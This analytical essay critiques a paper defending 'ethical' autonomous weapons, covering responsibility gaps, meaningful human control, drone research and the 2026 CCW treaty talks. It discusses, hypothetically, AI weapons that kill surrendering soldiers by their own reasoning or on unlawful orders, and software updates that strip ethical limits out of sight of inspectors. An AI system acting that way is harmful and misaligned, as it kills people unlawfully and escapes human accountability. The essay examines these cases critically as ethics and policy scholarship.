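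Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis require only that their ethical LAW obey the laws of war and its rules of engagement, and they recommend it because it would keep to its code under any pressure. They cite DeBaets's *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* (2014), which distinguishes this kind of obedience from full moral agency. DeBaets thinks a robot that always followed its rules would most likely not be a full moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to set the rules aside when necessary. The robot might still do a great deal to prevent atrocities. This view would have been a better foundation for the paper than Nadeau's essay, because it gives a reason to want obedient machines without declaring everyone else incapable of ethics.

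Other philosophers oppose the weapons because they consider acting for reasons important. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral reasoning cannot be turned into code and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. The article rejects their objection and finds nothing wrong with autonomous weapons in principle.

Nadeau's premise about people also creates a problem for the rest of the paper. Umbrello and colleagues say that the argument makes it highly controversial to hold people liable for what they do in war. But if people are rarely responsible for their actions, that applies not only to infantrymen but also to the generals who deploy the weapons, the engineers who program them and the ministers who sign the proposed treaty. The authors even say that their conclusion places a moral obligation "on us, as lawmakers,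 ethicists, and society in general", although the same conclusion implies that these people cannot act ethically.

They could reply that sanctions work as incentives even on people who are not truly responsible, just as a fence works on cattle. They could also say that drafting a treaty is one of the rare situations in which people reason before they act. That is probably true, but if so, approving a target list is another, and humans can be responsible for what happens on the battlefield after all.

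### Who answers for an unlawful killing

If the machine is not responsible for what it does, either somebody else is or nobody is. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the second possibility, in which a machine does wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis do not discuss this possibility. The best-known argument for it is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), but they mention Sparrow only as a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

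Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled surrender. The machine does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. There is no targeting error or confusion in the orders. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

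The programmer is hard to blame for the attack, because the machine Sparrow imagines learns from experience and revises its own aims, so its designers could not have predicted what it did. The more the machine decided for itself, the less responsible they are for the decision. A programmer who skipped the tests would be negligent, but a careful one seems to have done nothing wrong.

The commander sent the aircraft out, and armies are used to blaming commanders. Sparrow accepts that we could insist on holding the commander responsible, but officers would then sometimes take the entire blame for actions they had no control over. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's passage the classic statement of the argument.

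The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself, and Nadeau's argument implies that the blame belongs there. Sparrow objects that nobody can punish a machine. A court could order the aircraft destroyed, but this hardly seems a penalty if the aircraft has nothing to lose. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

Sparrow thinks the responsibility gap makes such weapons unethical to use, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone answers for their deaths. Killing them when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin. Their families are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. And war crimes will probably become more common if nobody can be prosecuted for them.

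Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than its title suggests. He says that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no new problem. A responsibility gap arises only when a machine is too independent for people to be held responsible for what it does, yet too unlike a person to be held responsible itself. An ethical LAW as Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis define it leaves no such gap, because it follows its rules. If it bombed surrendering soldiers, it would have malfunctioned, and investigators would treat it like a faulty missile. Sparrow's problem would arise only if the authors claimed that the machine was a free agent instead of promising that it would reliably obey.

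### Ways to close the gap

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, thinks that Sparrow's argument excuses the people who deploy the weapon too easily. They cannot know that it will bomb a particular column at a particular moment, but they know that it is likely to behave in ways they have not foreseen. They impose a risk on everyone in the area when they send it out anyway, and we can ask whether taking that risk was reasonable or reckless. Sullins makes a similar point about guard dogs, placing most of the blame for an attack on whoever decided to keep and use the dog. We already blame drunk drivers for crashes that they neither intended nor predicted.

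In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by arguing that an army already spreads responsibility along its chain of command, so there is no need to find one person who caused everything. Under the related legal doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits machines imperfectly because it presupposes a subordinate who committed a crime. But an officer who keeps using an autonomous aircraft after its first unlawful attack can hardly claim ignorance.

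States can also compensate victims. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan and went on a shooting rampage. The United States compensated the victims' families, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. A state could do the same for a machine's victims without proving that anyone was at fault. This would meet only part of Sparrow's demand, though, because Bales also went to prison for life, whereas in the case of the aircraft there might be compensation but no trial.

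According to *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an army may use an autonomous weapon only if some person accepts responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit". Under their proposal, that person is responsible if the aircraft bombs the surrendering column.

This proposal addresses Sparrow's worry about fairness, because blaming people for something beyond their control is less unfair if they agreed to it. It might also keep badly understood weapons out of use, since few officers would risk their reputations on one. But the agreement has to be voluntary, which is hard to ensure in an army, where people are expected to follow orders. A lieutenant who signs because a colonel expects it has hardly agreed voluntarily. The proposal works best if the person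 who signs is senior enough to refuse.

### Umbrello's later account of control

Sparrow grants that requiring a human operator to approve each attack would avoid the gap for a time, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as battles get faster. In a 2021 article on meaningful human control, Umbrello questions whether the operator's approval was ever so important. Meaningful human control means that people keep enough control over a weapon that its actions follow their reasons and can be traced to them. Umbrello argues that this control exists at two levels.

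At the level of military operations, Umbrello takes up Merel Ekelhof's point that fighter pilots depend on earlier checks by other people. In Ekelhof's example, an air strike on a military compound at night in heavy rain, the pilot cannot see the target. The pilot operates the weapon but understands little of the situation, so Umbrello locates meaningful control in the military organisation as a whole. An autonomous aircraft in the pilot's place would work within the same plan.

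The other level is design, where Umbrello follows the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved. Under "tracing", at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may justly blame them for its effects. A commander who can switch the weapon off but has no idea why it acts as it does fails the tracing condition, though the weapon's designers might satisfy it.

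Umbrello applies this to a weapon that kills civilians. If the deaths fall within the area and level of harm that planners approved beforehand, responsibility traces back to the briefing. If the weapon exceeds those limits, investigators should ask whether its designers made it as responsive as possible to the intentions of the people in charge. If the designers did not, the weapon was never under meaningful human control and deploying it was unlawful.

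The account works better for aircraft than for ground robots. Umbrello concedes that a ground weapon will often meet situations that no briefing anticipated, and that planning may then provide too little control. Spreading control among planners, lawyers, programmers and commanders also creates a danger, because each can blame the others. Tracing guards against this only if an army decides before the weapon leaves the base who is answerable.

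The 2019 paper proposed making autonomous weapons the only combatants and suggested that they alone might make genuinely ethical decisions, but the 2021 article says that it does not advocate developing fully autonomous weapons. Umbrello's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), goes further and urges readers to resist any account that equates a weapon's autonomy with a human being's. It finds meaningful control possible only for certain aerial weapons and excludes human-like ones. It also says that weapons should remain prohibited until they can recognise, for instance, that a soldier is out of the fight. Umbrello admits to some sympathy for the objection from human dignity, because he values martial virtues that count for less when machines fight.

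Umbrello does not present any of this as a change of mind, and he still opposes a blanket ban. In the thesis, he calls his proposal a "middle path", and Jai Galliott uses the same phrase in the foreword to Umbrello's later book, *Designed for Death* (2022). Galliott expects that only states with no interest in autonomous weapons would sign a total ban. He also accuses Sparrow of offering a false choice between blaming a robot and blaming a person unfairly, and says the book's main purpose is to untangle it. The book treats many of the ethical problems as design problems, using value sensitive design.

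This solution does not use Nadeau's argument, which makes the machine responsible, whereas tracing requires a responsible human. An account that needs planners and designers to answer for their decisions also cannot accept Nadeau's claim that people hardly ever act for reasons.

Tracking also has a weakness. Umbrello sometimes describes it as responsiveness to relevant *moral* reasons and sometimes as responsiveness to the intentions of the people in charge. The two conflict when a government wants prisoners killed. A weapon that bombed the surrendering column on such a government's orders would follow its owners' intentions exactly. It would kill the soldiers without creating a responsibility gap, because investigators could easily trace the decision.

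## Cheaper wars, wider spread and the rules the authors propose

Even if machines obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, they might kill more people unlawfully, because governments might use them more often. Umbrello and colleagues take this objection from campaigners for a ban.

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis trace the danger to four properties of autonomous weapons. They would be cheap compared with soldiers, so a state could keep more of them than any standing army has troops. They would be effective, so their owner could expect to win. They would be expendable, because losing one would not kill a soldier. And they would be precise, so a leader might approve a strike on a crowded street that would be unthinkable with an ordinary bomb. These properties would help the weapons spread and would lower the threshold for war, because a government facing less expense and risk would fight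 over smaller things. Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect, since a rational government would consider using them only in an extreme emergency.

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis give the example of the United States, which steadily increased its use of drones against the Islamic State and similar groups because drones were cheap and fairly precise. They expect weapons without a human operator to be even cheaper and therefore to spread further.

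Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks a year and wrongfully kills 10 people per 100 attacks, or 100 people in all. It then buys machines that halve the rate to 5 per 100. If it still makes 1,000 attacks, it wrongfully kills 50 people. But if the machines are so cheap and safe that it makes 3,000 attacks, it wrongfully kills 150. With the rate halved, the total rises once the number of attacks more than doubles. A machine can therefore pass the authors' test by judging better than a soldier in every attack and still increase the number of innocent people killed.

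### What drones have done to the appetite for force

Nobody has comparable evidence on fully autonomous weapons. The nearest substitute is research on remotely piloted drones, which also keep their owner's soldiers out of danger.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, ran survey experiments in which Americans read invented news stories about military operations. Respondents were more willing to support a war fought with drones than one fought with ground troops, with support for piloted aircraft in between, whatever the mission's purpose. Using drones affected support about as much as a war's chances of success did, though less than many critics of drones had claimed. The experiments in *Prone to Drone* also found that people were more willing to support force when it involved drones, because they saw drones as less risky than ground troops.

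These results may overstate the effect. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), which extends Walsh and Schulzke's design, points out that leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground troops would be in unusual danger. Respondents who read about a drone strike may therefore be reacting partly to the kind of conflict they imagine.

Precision also made the public more demanding. In one of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, respondents regretted the same civilian deaths more when they had read that the weapon was accurate. In another, about planned drone strikes in Yemen, support fell when the planners could not be sure that all the victims would be fighters. It fell less when respondents learned that the insurgents had never targeted the United States. Public opinion could therefore restrain the use of precise weapons, but only where people hear about the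 deaths and the government has to care what they think.

Leaders' choices matter more directly. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with senior military officers, and according to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, no team proposed a retaliatory strike after an enemy shot down its drone. In parallel games with a crewed aircraft, every team did. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint" in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He concludes in his later book, *The Remote Revolution*, that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate.

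So the expendability that critics fear because it makes attacks easier to order also makes countries less likely to retaliate when they lose a weapon. This answers the objection better than anything in the paper. It may not fully apply to autonomous weapons, though, because the officers in the wargames had time to decide that a lost drone was not worth a fight, and a swarm that returns fire within seconds might not give them that time.

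### Precision and the threat of the swarm

Umbrello and colleagues reply first that precise weapons replace cruder ones. This can reduce wrongful deaths even when the number of attacks rises. If the army in the example had been using bombs that killed 20 people wrongfully per 100 attacks, its 1,000 attacks would have killed 200, and 3,000 attacks by machines would kill fewer. But the reply works only for attacks that would have happened anyway, because an additional strike adds to the deaths, even if it is precise.

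They also suggest that the spread of ethical LAWs might not be undesirable, because such weapons would "almost by definition" not extend a war beyond its initial scope. This doesn't follow from the definition, because if a government widens the war and orders the machines across another border, they can still fight lawfully there.

They also reply that autonomous weapons could prevent wars by making retaliation certain. They imagine a state warning its enemy that a first strike would bring a swarm to "poison your streams, set fire to your farms", wreck infrastructure, destroy armies and assassinate leaders.

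An ethical LAW could not carry out much of this threat. The Hague Regulations prohibit poison, and Additional Protocol I forbids destroying crops and drinking water to deprive civilians of them. The swarm could lawfully destroy the enemy's army, and perhaps kill leaders who command it, but it would have to leave the streams and farms alone. An enemy who knew this would discount the threat. To make it credible, a state would need either weapons the authors want to prohibit or a quick way to remove the ethical programming from the weapons they would allow.

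The replies are also in tension, because precision is supposed to make war less terrible, while deterrence works by making war terrible enough to avoid. A weapon might do both if it threatened only armies and rulers, but the authors' swarm threatens everyone.

### Replacing nuclear weapons

The boldest reply is that autonomous weapons could make nuclear arsenals irrelevant and so lower the risk of human annihilation. In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, so a state that started one might starve its own people. Umbrello and colleagues cite Seth Baum's point that autonomous weapons could provide "winter-safe deterrence", a threat of retaliation without that danger.

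Baum (2015) does coin the phrase in *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, but doesn't evaluate autonomous weapons there. Baum estimates that the world, which then had about 16,000 nuclear weapons, could safely keep about 50, and looks for other weapons to replace the lost deterrence. Baum considers the most promising options to be neutron bombs exploded high above the ground, nuclear explosions at very high altitude that destroy electrical equipment, and non-contagious biological weapons such as anthrax. The misreading is surprising because Baum thanks Umbrello for help formatting the manuscript.

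Baum sees problems with the nearest candidates. Conventional forces do damage gradually, so relying on them might lead to smaller but more frequent wars. Accurate conventional missiles that could hit any place on Earth within an hour might deter only lesser aggression. Russia and China also fear that the United States could one day use such missiles to destroy their nuclear weapons in a first strike. A swarm that could hunt down missile launchers would raise the same fear, and a government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to build more of them or fire them early.

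Baum also warns that replacing nuclear weapons with less destructive ones could tempt states to use the new weapons more often. Baum would accept this, because humanity can recover from many small wars and might not recover from one nuclear war, but admits that this is "small comfort" to the people who would die in the small ones. Umbrello and colleagues could similarly concede that autonomous weapons make states more willing to go to war, but argue that the benefits outweigh the harm of the additional wars.

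### Machines as an alternative to war

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, Nathan Wood (2022) draws on the work of Maciej Zając to defend the weapons more directly against the same objection. He points out that the United States could conquer Barbados or Grenada with almost no casualties but does not, because the political, economic and moral consequences of war deter it. Grenada is a poor example, since American troops invaded it in 1983, but the general point holds because states start far fewer easy wars than they could.

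Wood names Russia as a government that ignores such costs. But Russia's losses in Ukraine have not stopped it from fighting either, so Wood doubts that saving its soldiers' lives would make it much more willing to fight. This overlooks that a government that doesn't mind losing soldiers can still run short of them, and that a factory can replace machines faster than a country can raise recruits.

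Wood adds that the objection would also count against body armour and field hospitals, since they too reduce casualties. That is a fair challenge, but autonomous weapons could let a government fight without sending anyone, which body armour does not.

The most troubling part of Wood's case concerns humanitarian interventions that never happened. In 1994, killers in Rwanda murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. The United States stayed out, largely because 19 of its servicemen had died in Somalia the year before, and Bill Clinton later said that acting might have saved 300,000 lives. Sending machines could have removed the fear of losing more soldiers. Still, the machines would have had to pick out murderers with machetes in crowds of civilians, which is among the hardest targeting tasks. Wood also claims that the extra wars would be "almost exclusively" humanitarian, but machines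 would make war just as easy for a government that wants its neighbour's land.

Wood also proposes sending autonomous weapons in place of troops. NATO countries gave Ukraine arms but no combat units because they feared a war with Russia. Wood thinks advanced autonomous weapons could do nearly as much as NATO soldiers without making NATO a party to the fighting. Lin-Greenberg's wargames offer some support, suggesting that governments react less strongly when no people are at risk. But an aggressor can use the same method, for instance by supplying such weapons to separatists across a border.

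Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, question whether the objection belongs in the ethics of going to war. That branch of just war theory requires, among other things, that a war's total harm and expense be proportionate to its goals and that war be a last resort. (This proportionality test is separate from the legal rule for single attacks.) Critics argue that cheap machines would make more wars seem proportionate and tempt leaders to skip diplomacy.

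Blanchard and Taddeo answer that nobody can calculate the harm from a series of future wars, because the severity and length of one war affect the next in no regular pattern. New weapons also change what counts as a war, so the numbers of wars before and after their introduction would not be comparable. A leader who attacks before trying the alternatives violates the principle of last resort and acts unjustly whatever the weapon, and the fault is the leader's.

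They also accuse both sides of confusing precision with proportionality. A weapon's blast radius is fixed, but proportionality depends on what a particular war is for and how an army fights it. This is a reason to doubt the paper's suggestion that precise weapons will make war more ethical.

Blanchard and Taddeo are right about the theory, but the worry remains, and they acknowledge that the feared wars may happen. A treaty can restrict a weapon because it makes wrongdoing easier, just as a town can restrict alcohol at football matches even though the fan who throws a punch is to blame. Blanchard and Taddeo's own example of Kosovo shows the danger. NATO bombed from high altitude to protect its crews, which shifted the risk onto civilians, and some critics think it had not exhausted the alternatives to war.

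### The proposed rules

Umbrello and colleagues also propose a new CCW protocol that would prohibit every autonomous weapon that lacks agreed moral programming (the laws of war and the rules of engagement) or judgement at least equal to a person's, with sanctions against states that ignore it. They want states to develop the weapons openly and to review them under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law.

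The authors regard this as one part of a larger set of rules, which should be precautionary and flexible enough to change with the technology. It is a reasonable sketch and stricter than anything in force, but it would work best for a government that already wanted to obey the law.

A government could exploit the rules of engagement. States usually keep these secret, so it is hard to see how all parties could agree on them. They can also be very loose. In Pakistan's tribal areas, the United States carried out "signature strikes", drone attacks on people it had not identified but whose behaviour seemed to fit that of militants. As Walsh and Schulzke note, many men there carried guns and travelled in groups for safety, so the drones probably killed some who were no threat to the United States. An autonomous weapon programmed with the same criteria would apply them automatically, and the government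 that owned it would still describe it as ethical.

Inspectors can count missiles, but an autonomous weapon's software can change after they leave. A weapon could pass every test and receive new software the next day, along with the rest of the fleet, and look the same. The swarm threat gives its owner a motive to prepare such an update. A total ban has a similar weakness, since a state could keep weapons that require a person's approval to fire and later remove that requirement. But inspectors would find it easier to establish that a machine cannot fire without a person than that it makes good decisions about when to fire.

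The authors admit that secrecy brings military advantages. They answer with the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that openness speeds up science because other people find the mistakes. This may be true in a laboratory, but in war an enemy who knows how a weapon recognises surrender can fake it, and one who knows which objects the weapon won't attack can hide behind them. Article 36 doesn't require openness either, since each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States has never ratified the protocol that contains it.

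The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom are all developing these weapons, and each can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, including sanctions against itself.

Umbrello and colleagues warn that armed groups could develop fully autonomous weapons, but all the rules they propose are for states. Armed groups sign no treaties and take no part in the Geneva talks. Controls on exports and components might slow the spread, but they would be hard to enforce for a weapon whose main attraction is its low price, especially if rich countries were mass-producing the ethical version and some of those weapons went missing.

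### Banning some and regulating the rest

The later treaty talks have moved towards an approach that is also selective, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, would also prohibit systems whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

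The two-part approach only superficially resembles the authors' proposal. Their model weapon, a machine that hunts enemy soldiers beyond human control and judges better than a person, would be legal under their protocol but illegal under the two-part approach, however well it performed. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles would need agreed moral programming under their rules if nobody controlled it, while the two-part approach could simply limit where and how long it operates. Such limits are easier to check because they concern what a weapon attacks and who supervises it, not how well it judges.

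Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, a treaty looked possible. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in 2027. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against.

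Supporters argue that the weapons will soon become too common to regulate. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, told a forum in New York in September that the technology was spreading beyond a few advanced states, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). He also wanted the rules to assure states that restraint would not weaken their security.

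The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. In a working paper that Edwards quotes, it argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that states can update non-binding rules faster as the technology changes. It added that autonomy, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians, so hampering "responsible innovation" would defeat the treaty's humanitarian purpose. Umbrello and colleagues make a very similar case against a blanket ban, but they want binding rules and sanctions, which the United States does not want.

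Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so delegates had to negotiate informally. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested combining binding and non-binding parts.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft became weaker on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed. The word "protocol" became "instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still included an instruction for states to "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate"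 and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

The instrument is due by 2028, must again be agreed by consensus, and might not be legally binding. ABC News reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but granted that the glass might be half empty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

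The authors' protocol would need the same consensus. It might appeal to the United States more than a ban would, because it lets states build autonomous weapons, but Russia would not accept even the word "prohibitions", and the protocol is mainly a prohibition. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now pursue them elsewhere. A group of states did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it.
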